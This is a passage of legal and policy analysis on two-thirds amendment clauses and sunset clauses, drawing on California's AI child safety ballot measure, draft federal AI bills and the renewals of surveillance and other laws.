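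John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy said in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* that if new dangers appear as the technology evolves, "We can't just come back and change this in a year or two." His group also helped circulate a February letter to legislators, which Common Cause (2026) published, warning that the measure would exempt AI companies from protections that California consumers already had. In March a coalition that included the privacy group EPIC (2026) asked OpenAI to withdraw the initiative, arguing that it "cements" protections that are too narrow.

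Companies would have had to assess and reduce risks of "severe harm" to children, which the text limited to significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. The definition excluded emotional distress, and adding it later would have taken 54 and 27 votes.

The sponsors mostly defended the measure's contents and said little about the clause. Common Sense Media (2026) called the measure the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the country. Steyer argued that competing measures would confuse voters and that children needed protection now, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*. There is a reasonable case for the clause itself. Technology companies had just lobbied successfully against a bill that Common Sense Media wanted, and they could have lobbied every year for a weaker law.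 The clause would have stopped them from winning with a narrow majority. It was also more flexible than the California default, under which the legislature could have changed nothing without voter approval.

Recent votes suggest that the two-thirds rule would have been a real obstacle but not an impossible one. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* records that the bill Newsom vetoed had passed the Assembly by 59 to 12, five votes more than the 54 a two-thirds rule requires. Six more absences or defections would have defeated it under that rule, and it would have failed a seven-eighths rule by 11 votes. A milder bill, SB 1119, another chatbot bill by Padilla, passed the Senate by 39 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2026). A two-thirds clause is most likely to block bills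 that companies strongly oppose, and these are often the ones that strengthen a law most.

The stricter bill failed because the governor vetoed it, not because of the 59 votes. California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it has not done so for more than 40 years. For amendments, the initiative required both a two-thirds vote and the governor's signature. Read literally, this would have ruled out an override, so the governor could have blocked an amendment that every legislator supported.

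The purpose condition might have caused more trouble than the vote count. Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's text lists nine purposes, and many of them describe a method when an aim would have been enough. One is to require companies to use age assurance technology. Suppose that in 2030 the legislature found a better way to protect children without guessing anyone's age, and wanted to drop the age checks. A company that sold age-checking software could sue, arguing that the amendment removed something the voters had named as a purpose.

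Another listed purpose is for the attorney general to enforce the requirements, and the text gave that office exclusive authority over the new duties. If legislators later let families sue over those duties, they could argue that the change made children safer, and a company could answer that voters had chosen a single public enforcer. Under *Amwest* a court would start by presuming the amendment valid, but the result would be uncertain until the case ended. Weakening the duties, for example by exempting small companies from audits, would probably have failed, as the surety exemption did.

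Neither initiative reached the ballot, because both fell short on signatures. Hackeling (2026) notified county officials on 7 July that Common Sense Media's original measure had failed, in *Failure of 2002, Related to Artificial Intelligence*. The merged measure needed 546,651 signatures by 10 August, and on 21 August Hackeling (2026) told the counties in *Failure of 2013, Related to Artificial Intelligence and Child Safety* that its supporters had filed too few (the numbers in both titles are the state's tracking numbers). The sponsors may have stopped collecting signatures once legislators took up the subject, so the failure is not evidence of what voters thought of the clause.

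Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents have sued OpenAI. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits the time minors can spend with chatbots and requires operators to alert parents to a threat of self-harm. It also addresses the gap that critics had found in the initiative, since companies can be liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against harm to users' mental health.

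Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all took part in negotiating the law, even though it went through the legislature, and that Anthropic secured an exclusion because it does not allow users under 18. OpenAI supported the law, and O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, expects that further study can improve key provisions as the technology evolves. Because the law is an ordinary statute, amending it will take 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate, instead of 54 and 27. The same majorities could also weaken the law, so its supporters will have to watch for that every year.

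### Drafting the clause

A drafter can make a duty hard to weaken but easy to strengthen by describing what an amendment does to the text. For a frontier AI law in which section 4 contains the duty to test models before release, the clause might read:

> The Legislature may amend section 4 by a majority of the members of each house, but an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the members of each house if it removes a duty in section 4, exempts a class of developers or models from such a duty, lowers a penalty for breaching such a duty, or delays the start of such a duty.

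With this wording, a court could usually decide which majority applies by reading the amendment, without working out what the voters or the legislature had hoped to achieve. The surety exemption in *Amwest* would have stood, because it passed with the two-thirds it would have needed. A drafter who would have wanted it to fail should also keep a purpose condition that states aims, such as preventing serious harm to the public, and does not name particular tools or agencies.

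The clause above does not cover changes elsewhere in the act, such as a narrower definition of a covered model. The drafter could extend it to any change that has the same effect, but this would lead to more argument in court about what counts as the same effect. Listing every related subject is riskier, as Proposition 22 showed. The clause also has to require a two-thirds vote to amend the clause itself, or it will have the same gap as New Zealand's electoral law.

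Drafters should limit how long the protection lasts. Washington's two years would cover the early period when a law has few defenders. For an AI law, a drafter might choose four or five years, so that the protection outlasts at least one election for governor. After that, a simple majority could correct a testing duty that had become outdated, as the Delaney Clause did, and the duty would stay in force until the legislature changed it.

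## Writing a sunset clause

When a time-limited two-thirds clause expires, the duty it protected stays in force. Under a sunset clause, the duty itself ends unless the legislature votes to keep it. In Congress, this changes which side has to overcome a filibuster. If a federal audit duty has no end date, opponents need 60 senators to repeal it, so 41 supporters can protect it. If it has an end date, supporters need 60 senators to renew it, and 41 opponents, a House majority or a presidential veto can block the renewal.

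An end date also forces legislators to decide whether to keep a law. At the rate Berry and colleagues found, 12 to 14% of young federal programmes would end or change form within three years. If every young programme had a three-year sunset clause, Congress would have to vote to renew each one or let it end.

### Arguments for and against temporary laws

The law professor Jacob Gersen set out the main case for temporary laws in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). A legislature facing a new risk knows little about its size or which remedies work. A temporary law lets the legislature act immediately and decide again later with better information, and it can limit the damage from a panic because the second vote comes after people have calmed down. Legislatures could revisit permanent laws as they learn more, but the survival studies suggest that they seldom do.

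Gersen also argued that temporary laws move power from the executive to the legislature. An agency whose powers end in three years has to ask Congress to renew them, and the committees that handle the request can demand changes in return. The committees have less to bargain with when the powers are permanent, because the president can veto a bill that cuts them.

*Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), by the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás, distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws, which apply a different rule to a limited group for a limited time so that the legislature can see its effects. Ranchordás thinks legislators are too quick to dismiss both as harmful to legal certainty. People can plan around a temporary rule if they know from the start when it ends and how the legislature will judge it.

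Utah's AI office runs something close to an experiment when it exempts a single company from a rule for a year. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, its first such agreement, for a student mental health chatbot, helped shape a 2025 state law on mental health chatbots. This is only one case, and the company had applied to take part.

Rebecca Kysar, a tax law scholar, argued against temporary laws in *Lasting Legislation* (2011). Renewing a law repeatedly takes up legislative time, and people can't plan around a law that may expire. Each expiry date also brings lobbyists back, and legislators who benefit from their attention and campaign donations have little reason to settle the matter. For example, Congress created the US research tax credit as a temporary measure in 1981 and renewed it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Congress would hardly have needed 34 years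 to learn whether the credit worked, so the renewals were probably not a way of evaluating it.

A drafter can compare these arguments with rough arithmetic. Suppose that an audit duty has a 70% chance of doing good and a 30% chance of being a waste, and that the good and the waste would be equally large. Suppose also that Congress would repeal a wasteful duty 10% of the time without an end date, and drop it 70% of the time with one. The end date would then remove a wasteful duty in an extra 18 cases out of 100 (30% × 60%).

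But Congress might also fail to renew a useful duty. If it did so more than about 26% of the time, more than 18 useful duties would lapse out of every 100 duties enacted (70% × 26%), and the law would be better without an end date. If losing a useful duty were three times as bad as keeping a wasteful one, Congress would have to renew useful duties at least 91% of the time for the end date to be worth including. These percentages are invented, and a drafter can substitute others, but the result depends heavily on how reliably the legislature renews laws that work.

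### The dispute over crisis laws in finance

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks Congress should put an end date on any major financial law it passes in a crisis. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds brought down the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The Senate approved the final text 99 to 0 and the House 423 to 3. Romano's *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) reviews the research on four of the act's main rules, including a ban on auditors selling certain consulting services to companies they audit. Most of the studies gave little reason to expect the rules to work.

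Romano's *Regulating in the Dark* (2012) extended the argument to the Dodd-Frank Act. Voters demand action during a crisis, when lawmakers know least about its causes, so lawmakers adopt whatever proposals are already available. The veto points that make laws hard to pass later make the mistakes hard to correct. Romano would require Congress to review such a law after a fixed number of years and reenact it if it should continue. Until then, agencies would have broad power to grant exemptions.

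John Coffee, a securities law professor at Columbia, argued against sunset clauses for post-crisis financial laws in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). Millions of investors each have a little at stake, so they organise only when a crash makes them angry, while banks are few and always organised. Regulation therefore follows what Coffee calls a "regulatory sine curve", tightening after a crash and loosening as people forget. A compulsory renewal vote would probably come while regulation was loosening, when the industry could strip the law of whatever it disliked. On this view a flawed crisis law is worth keeping, because Congress passes serious reform only after a crisis.

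One Sarbanes-Oxley rule gives some support to both Romano and Coffee. The act required outside auditors to check companies' internal financial controls, which cost far more than regulators had predicted. The Securities and Exchange Commission kept postponing this check for the smallest companies, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. Romano could object that the correction took eight years. Coffee could reply that Congress made the correction without an end date in the law, and that the change was the one companies wanted. The 2018 change to Dodd-Frank's bank threshold can be read in the same two ways.

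Romano expects lawmakers to know more when a law expires, and Coffee expects the public to care less. Both could be right about finance, but Coffee's prediction is uncertain for AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, traces a shift in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan gave this as a reason for supporting the June draft of the Great American AI Act, so the draft was partly a response to a scare. Confidence usually returns between financial crashes, but AI models keep getting more capable, so a renewal vote could easily follow a worse scare and produce a stronger law.

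Coffee's argument matters most for duties that protect a scattered public and much less for provisions that companies want, because companies will ask for renewal even when the public isn't paying attention.

### Choosing what expires

Pre-emption is the clearest example of a provision that companies want. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the text of the June draft, set a three-year limit on pre-emption but also on most of the federal rules that would replace state law:

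- Section 102 wrote the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's office for evaluating AI models, into statute and authorised $100 million a year for it.
- Section 111 required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and let the commerce secretary write detailed rules.
- Section 112 required large developers to hire licensed outside auditors every six months.
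- Section 121 barred states from "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

Bullock describes the draft as a trade. Representative Jay Obernolte, who had long wanted to pre-empt state AI laws, accepted real federal duties, and Trahan accepted broad pre-emption. Both halves had the same end date, so each side would lose something if Congress did nothing. But each section's end date was set separately, so Congress could have renewed the pre-emption in section 121 and let the federal duties expire, which large developers would have had a strong reason to request.

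A sunset clause is a poor fit for the Center. Bullock argues that the federal government can't build technical expertise in days or even months, so it should start before the need arises. The draft let the Center pay experts far more than normal government salaries, but people with other offers may hesitate to join an office whose powers end in three years. The Center predates the draft, so it might have survived the expiry of section 102, but it would have lost its new legal basis. Its power to license auditors would have expired with section 112.

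The draft's whistleblower protection had no end date, but it covered only people who reported violations of federal law related to AI. If sections 111 and 112 had expired, there would have been far fewer violations to report. Before giving a provision an end date, a drafter should check which of the remaining provisions depend on it.

Utah's sunset clause repeals only the chapter of the state code that contains the AI office and its programme of temporary exemptions. The duty to tell customers that they are dealing with generative AI is in a different chapter, so it should survive. A drafter can avoid confusion by listing the sections that expire instead of referring to "this act".

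### Choosing how long it runs

Legislators can choose an end date for political reasons. Congress set the Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the government, to expire on 3 March 1801, the last full day of President John Adams's term. The law protected Adams and his party from their critics and would expire before an opponent could use it against them. A drafter who is offered an end date should work out who will probably hold power on that day. A federal law passed in early 2027 with a three-year limit would come up for renewal under a president and Congress elected in November 2028.

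A three-year sunset also leaves little time to gather evidence. In the June draft, the three years ran from enactment, but large developers had up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, so these duties would have applied for about two years. If an evaluation takes six months and passing a renewal takes another six, only one year of experience could inform the vote.

A delayed start leaves even less time to gather evidence. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues. If the law expired three years after enactment, and evaluation and renewal again took a year, Congress would have six months of evidence. Counting the three years from the date the duties begin would give it two years of evidence.

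The right length also depends on how fast the subject changes. A technical test for AI models may need replacing within months, as METR's set of tasks did, while a new office may need five years or more to show results. The June draft varied its dates in this way. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the draft would have extended a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information until 2035.

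The exact expiry date matters too, as Utah's 2025 renewal shows. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), the bill that extended the act, gives the old repeal date as 1 May 2025, not the 7 May that the Future of Privacy Forum reported. Without approval from two-thirds of all members of each chamber, the bill could not take effect until 7 May, six days after the act would have ended. A smaller majority would therefore have renewed the act too late, and a court might have had to decide whether the renewal revived it.

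The new date of 1 July 2027 solves this problem. Utah's legislature meets from January to March, and bills normally take effect in early May, so a simple majority can renew the act in time. In 2026 the legislature passed HB 320, which changed the AI office's duties and exemption programme but kept the repeal date. To renew the act, legislators have to vote in early 2027 unless they meet in a special session.

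### Evaluating the law before the vote

A renewal vote produces the learning that Gersen hoped for only if legislators have evidence before they vote. Congress got the order wrong with the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sixteen of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006, in an act that also ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the department's use of some surveillance powers. The first audits, published a year later, found serious misuse of the letters that let the FBI demand records without a judge's approval. Those letters weren't among the 16 expiring provisions, but the findings might have made Congress more cautious about the provisions that were.

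The June draft had a similar timing problem. It required the Center's director to report to Congress on 1 January each year, starting in 2028. If Congress had passed it on 1 January 2027, the first report would have been due as the audits were starting, and the third on the day the law expired. Only the January 2029 report would have covered a useful period and arrived in time.

The director would also have been reporting on a law that the Center's powers depended on. The only other relevant study, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, covered rules that hinder AI innovation. Legislators would have had an official account of the burdens, but only an office with a stake in the law would have reported on the benefits.

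The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), took a better approach. It called for annual GAO reports on whether there were enough licensed auditors and whether they were independent of the industry. A sunset clause could also require a wider GAO evaluation, due a year before the expiry date, of how many weaknesses the auditors had found, how many the companies had fixed, and what compliance had cost.

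The evaluator also needs information from before the duties begin, such as which companies already published frameworks and what those frameworks covered. Incident counts should be interpreted with particular care, because a rise could mean more accidents or better reporting.

Ranchordás's experiments would ideally include a comparison group, which is hard to arrange for frontier AI because the same few developers operate in every state, and most of them already have to follow California's law. A federal law could introduce a duty in stages, for example by requiring audits every six months for half of the covered developers in the first year and annual audits for the others. With perhaps ten companies, the results would be weak evidence, but legislators would probably learn more from them than from a before-and-after comparison.

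Texas has combined evaluation with end dates since 1977. Most state agencies come up for renewal on a set date, usually every 12 years, and close if the legislature does not renew them. A commission made up mostly of legislators first reviews each agency and recommends changes. The legislature renews most agencies with amendments. The reviews are thorough partly because a permanent staff works only on them. Few sunset clauses fund such a staff.

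### Deciding what happens if nobody votes

Under most sunset clauses, the provision ends unless the legislature renews it. Whoever benefits from its ending can win by delaying the vote, while the other side has to pass a bill. The table shows who would be on each side under the recent AI texts.

| Provision | If nobody acts | Who gains | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal safety duties, June draft | End after three years | Large developers | Safety groups and their allies in Congress |
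| Pre-emption, June draft | Ends after three years | States with AI laws | Large developers |
| Pre-emption, July bill | Continues | Large developers | States and their allies in Congress |
| Emergency order, July bill | Ends after 45 or 90 days | The developer under the order | The commerce secretary |
| Utah's AI office and exemptions | End on 1 July 2027 | Critics of the exemptions | Companies that use them, and the office |

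The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the June draft. One reason was the uncertain reach of its pre-emption. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) judged that it could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock expected courts to read the pre-emption more broadly, and noted that no existing pre-emption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating". Bullock would have accepted federal transparency, audit and reporting rules that replaced only the state rules on those subjects.

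The July bill came closer to this. It pre-empted state rules on disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports, but left states free to protect children and to regulate how people use AI. States kept more of their powers than under the June draft, but lost the others indefinitely because the pre-emption had no end date. The lack of an end date fits the aim of avoiding a patchwork of state rules, as described in the Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

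The July bill also barred states from imposing new obligations on certain subjects, whether or not a federal duty on the same subject was in force. If a later Congress repealed the federal audit duty, or the Commerce Department stopped licensing auditors, states still couldn't require audits. No government would then be checking whether developers followed their own safety frameworks. Developers could keep it that way by doing nothing, because the states would need 60 senators to lift the ban.

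The June draft would have left a smaller gap at the start. Pre-emption would have begun on the day of enactment, but developers would have had up to a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors. California's law, already in force, could have stopped applying months before its federal replacement began.

When pre-emption ends, the old state laws should come back automatically. The Supreme Court ruled in *Tua v. Carriere* (1886) that a state insolvency law suspended by a federal bankruptcy act applied again once Congress had repealed that act. But under the June draft, states couldn't even pass new laws on AI development during the three years. Their laws would have returned with thresholds and definitions from 2025 or 2026. One clause could deal with all of these problems:

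> Section 121 applies only while sections 111 and 112 are in force and large frontier developers must comply with them. When section 121 stops applying, a State may enforce any law that section 121 displaced and need not reenact it first. A State may at any time enact a law that takes effect when section 121 stops applying.

This clause would not help if the agency neglected duties that were still in force. The drafter could also make pre-emption depend on a measurable condition, such as the Center having received an audit report on every large developer within the past 12 months. Developers would then want the agency to do its job, since they would lose pre-emption if it didn't. But one developer that refused an audit could end pre-emption for all, so the test should allow for a few missing reports.

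The three bills of late 2026 do not override stronger state laws, which removes the problem for now. The problem could return in negotiations, because companies still have reason to want one national rule.

Short end dates suit emergency powers better than they suit whole laws. Under the July bill, the commerce secretary could order a developer to stop training, releasing or using a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. The developer could ask for a hearing within the first ten days, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. The order would then lapse seven days after the decision unless the secretary had issued a final order. Final orders would last 90 days. The secretary could renew them any number of times, but each renewal would require a new written finding based on current facts.

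Here the default favours the developer, which seems right for an order that one official can issue before proving the case. Courts couldn't review a provisional order until a final one existed, except on constitutional grounds, so the 45-day limit is the developer's main protection. The risk is that a late hearing would leave too little time for a final order, which the secretary could issue only while the provisional one was in effect. The secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts. If a developer asked for a hearing on the tenth day and the secretary took the full 30 days, five days would remain to issue the final order. A drafter could pause the 45-day limit during any delay the developer caused.

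### Cases and duties already under way

A company might break a federal safety duty in the last month before the duty expires, and investigators might not discover this until a year later. A general federal statute preserves penalties incurred under a temporary law after that law expires, unless the law itself provides otherwise. State drafters should check whether their state has an equivalent statute.

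The general statute covers penalties and liabilities but not everything else that a law sets in motion. The June draft left several loose ends:

- Developers and auditors had to keep audit records for at least five years, under a section that expired after three.
- Licensed auditors were immune from most lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. If the catastrophe happened in the fourth year, a court would have to decide whether the immunity still applied.
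- Audit reports were exempt from freedom of information requests. After expiry, the government would have had to rely on the ordinary exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, although companies had handed over the reports on the promise of full confidentiality.
- The Center could spend the fees it had collected only on duties in a section that no longer existed.

These gaps could affect behaviour well before the expiry date. An auditor that expects to lose its immunity may refuse work in the third year, and a developer may give auditors less information if it thinks the reports could become public. A short clause would prevent this:

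> For an audit that began before section 112 expired, the expiry does not end the duty to keep records of the audit, the confidentiality of the reports on it, or the auditor's immunity for it.

Utah has the same problem with its exemptions. Before 2026, a company could get an exemption for 12 months and extend it once. HB 320 allows two extensions, so an agreement signed in June 2027 could run until June 2030, although the chapter that authorises it ends on 1 July 2027. HB 320 has no rule for agreements still running on that day. The office can already cancel an agreement at any time and for any reason, so companies would have little claim to keep their exemptions.

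Their customers could be in a worse position. If a clinic uses an AI service that is legal only under an exemption, its patients could lose the service overnight. Texas gives an abolished agency up to a year to finish its business. Utah could similarly let existing agreements run to the end of their current 12 months and have its Department of Commerce take over the audits.

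## Planning for the day a law expires

Congress has faced many votes like the one Utah's legislature faces in early 2027. It has usually renewed expiring technology laws with little debate, and has occasionally reformed them first. Since 2020 it has also let several laws expire even though most members wanted to keep them in some form.

### Laws that Congress kept renewing

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of October 1998 stopped states and cities from introducing taxes on internet access for three years. The pause was meant to give a commission time to work out a lasting policy. The commission needed a two-thirds vote to make a formal recommendation and never reached that threshold.

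The ban expired in October 2001, and Congress renewed it five weeks later for two years. It expired again in November 2003 and stayed lapsed for 13 months while senators argued about whether it should cover broadband over telephone lines, which some states taxed as a phone service. In December 2004 Congress restored the ban retroactively to the day it had lapsed and included broadband. States don't seem to have rushed to tax internet access during either gap, probably because they expected Congress to restore the ban. These gaps did far less harm than the lapses in the wind tax credit, since nobody had to build anything before a deadline.

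In 2007 Congress extended the ban, which had begun as a three-year pause, for seven years. It then kept the ban going with short extensions in spending bills, and made it permanent after 17 years in a customs bill that the Senate passed by 75 to 20 in February 2016.

Another pause is still in effect. In December 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration for eight years from writing rules to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft, except in response to deaths, serious injuries or dangerous incidents. The agency could still protect people on the ground. Supporters called this a learning period, because nobody yet knew which designs were safe and early rules might have stifled the industry. Congress extended the pause in 2012, in 2015 and, after several short-term extensions, in May 2024, this time until 1 January 2028.

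There was little to learn from for most of that time, because US commercial spacecraft did not carry a paying passenger until 2021, more than 16 years after the period began. In 2023 the research organisation RAND assessed the industry and recommended letting the limit expire, but Congress extended it. A drafter who wants to give a new industry time to learn could end the period after a set number of passenger flights, or on a fixed date if that comes sooner. For AI, the equivalent might be a number of completed audits.

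### Renewals that changed the law

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI get a secret court order for business records. It was one of two expiring provisions that Congress did not make permanent in 2006. Congress renewed it in 2010 and again in 2011 without changing its text. By then the government was using it to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, and many of the members who voted in 2011 did not know this. Officials had written a classified description for them, but the House Intelligence Committee did not share it with the rest of the House.

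Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, leaked the programme's existence in 2013. The next deadline was 1 June 2015, a few weeks after a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 did not authorise the programme. Congress ended the bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies, by 338 votes to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate. The Senate missed the deadline by two days. The expiry date forced a vote in both 2011 and 2015, but members and the public knew what the law was being used for only in 2015.

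There have been more of these fights over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies make US communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general procedures once a year, and the agencies choose the individual targets. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article from the news site anoni.net. The agencies also pick up messages that Americans exchange with those targets, and the FBI can search these without a warrant.

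Congress created the Section 702 surveillance power in 2008 with an end date and has set a new one at each renewal. The Congressional Research Service explains in *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) that members have generally used the renewals to amend the power. The 2024 renewal banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target. It also required yearly training for FBI staff who search the data and closer oversight of searches involving politicians, journalists or religious groups. But it extended the power to drug trafficking and required more kinds of companies to assist. An amendment that would have required a warrant to search for Americans' messages failed in the House in a 212–212 tie.

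The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 renewal can't explain most of that fall, because it largely codified approval procedures the FBI already had. The law's approaching expiration may have pushed the FBI to tighten those procedures, although the FBI was also under pressure from the court over improper searches.

### Lapses that most members did not want

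Section 215 expired again in March 2020, although both chambers had majorities for keeping it. The House passed a renewal by 278 to 136 four days before the deadline, and the Senate passed its own version by 80 to 16 in May. The president then threatened a veto, House leaders cancelled their vote, and the two chambers never agreed on a text. The FBI could keep using the power for investigations that had begun before the deadline. For new ones it went back to the narrower law of 2001, which covered records from businesses such as hotels and car rental firms. By 2025 Congress still had not restored the wider power.

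The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, auctions licences to use radio frequencies. Congress had renewed this power on time since 1993, usually in bills that relied on the revenue. In March 2023 the House passed another short extension, but Senator Mike Rounds blocked it in the Senate over frequencies that the military uses. The power lapsed on 9 March, and Congress did not restore it until 4 July 2025, almost 28 months later, in a budget law that extended it until 2034.

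While its auction authority was lapsed, the FCC could not hold ordinary auctions, and it concluded that it also could not issue licences it had already sold. T-Mobile had won more than 7,000 licences for $304 million in an auction that ended in August 2022. It received them in early 2024, after Congress passed a separate act authorising the FCC to issue them. Whoever drafted the expiry date had apparently not considered sales that would be unfinished on that date.

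The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share signs of hacking with each other or the government. Its first expiry date was 30 September 2025, which was also the last day of the federal budget year. Congress failed to fund the government that day, and the law lapsed along with the funding. The bill that ended the shutdown revived the law on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, when funding ran out again and the law lapsed for a few more days. The next extension ran to 30 September, and a stopgap funding bill then moved the date to 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

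Little public evidence shows what companies did during the two gaps. *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) includes warnings from industry groups and federal officials that a lapse could discourage sharing, but these don't show how many reports companies withheld. The law still protects information that companies shared before it expired. A company that found an intrusion in October 2025 had no such assurance and could not know whether Congress would later cover the gap.

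Few people argue that the cyber threat-sharing law should end. In November banks, utilities and other businesses asked Congress to extend its protections until 2035 through the annual defence bill, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). One obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law and insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). When a law is about to expire, people can use its renewal to try to get other measures passed.

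### The end of section 702 in June 2026

Section 702 came up for renewal again on 20 April 2026. The House voted down a five-year renewal, and then the 18-month renewal that President Trump had demanded (Michigan Public, 2026). Congress then passed a ten-day extension. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal with new penalties for misuse (Peller and Pecorin, 2026). The Senate would not consider it because Republican hardliners had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency (WYSU, 2026). The two chambers then agreed to a second short extension, to 12 June.

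By June the dispute had shifted to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had long supported section 702 refused to extend it unless the president reversed that choice. A procedural vote failed in the Senate on 5 June, when seven Republicans sided with the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On 11 June the House rejected a final short extension by 198 to 218, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported, and members left for a recess. The automatic repeal of section 702 took effect the next day.

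The surveillance continued after the expiry date because the 2008 act contains a savings clause, which keeps certain effects of a law in force after the law ends. Any order or directive in force on the expiry date continues until its own end date, and companies that obey it keep their protection from lawsuits, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court had approved a new year of surveillance on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center (2026), an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on the power, so collection can continue until March 2027. After that, the agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

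Some members of Congress doubted the clause would work. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that nobody had tested the idea in court, and the committee's Republican chair worried that companies would lose their legal protection. A former lawyer for the National Security Agency told Fortune (2026) that some companies might insist on a court order before cooperating. The clause's wording addresses the concern about legal protection, and a 2008 case is a close precedent for the other doubts. Yahoo refused to obey a directive during a gap that year between section 702 and the law before it. The surveillance court ruled that a similar clause kept the directive valid and ordered Yahoo to comply, and Congress later strengthened the wording. A company that refuses now risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public (2026).

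The clause provided an extra nine months, and it also took most of the pressure off Congress. As of 18 November, members still had not decided whether to restore section 702 in the defence bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters in both parties wanted to do so before the newly elected Congress took office, because the incoming Democratic majority would probably insist on reforms. More than 25 civil society groups objected to adding it at that stage without a proper debate. The sunset was supposed to give legislators a chance to reconsider the law, but members who had just lost their majority were hurrying to use that chance.

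Six days before the expiry, two Republican committee chairs, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Gersen's argument that temporary laws strengthen the legislature depends on the executive having no other way to get the power. An AI agency would have fewer alternatives than the intelligence services, since a president can't usually order private companies to submit to audits without a statute.

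### Sunset reviews in the states

States have far more experience than Congress with scheduled reviews, though they have mostly reviewed agencies, not rules. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1981. Most worked much like the one in Texas. Richard Kearney's survey *Sunset* (1990) found that about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws by the end of the 1980s. Reviews took more staff and committee time than legislators expected, and seldom led them to abolish an agency of any size.

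Common Cause, which had campaigned for the laws, found in 1982 that states had reviewed roughly 1,500 agencies, closed a little under a quarter, changed about a third and kept the rest much as they were. That closure rate is high compared with anything Congress has done, but most of the closed bodies were small, such as boards that licensed a single trade. Closing them saved little money, and in Colorado's first round the reviews cost many times what the closures saved.

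Texas reports better value, with its own sunset commission estimating that reviews have saved the state about $1 billion since 1977, many times what they cost. The state has abolished around 40 agencies and merged more than 50 others. Some of those mergers would probably have happened anyway, so the estimate is likely too high. Russell Sobel and John Dove compared all 50 states in 2012 and found that states with sunset provisions had less regulation, but states that wanted less regulation may also have been more likely to adopt them.

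Even Texas has had trouble renewing agencies on time. In 2009 the legislature adjourned without renewing five agencies, including the transportation department, and the governor called a special session to save them. In 2017 the lieutenant governor held up a bill that renewed the state medical board and several other agencies, although nobody in the dispute wanted Texas to stop licensing doctors. He did it to force a special session on which toilets transgender people could use. The session renewed the agencies but did not pass the toilet law.

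### How often a deadline produced a real review

The table sorts every deadline that ended a term of at least a year for the six federal laws above, leaving out stopgaps. If a law lapsed but Congress agreed on a multi-year renewal within about a year, the deadline counts as a renewal.

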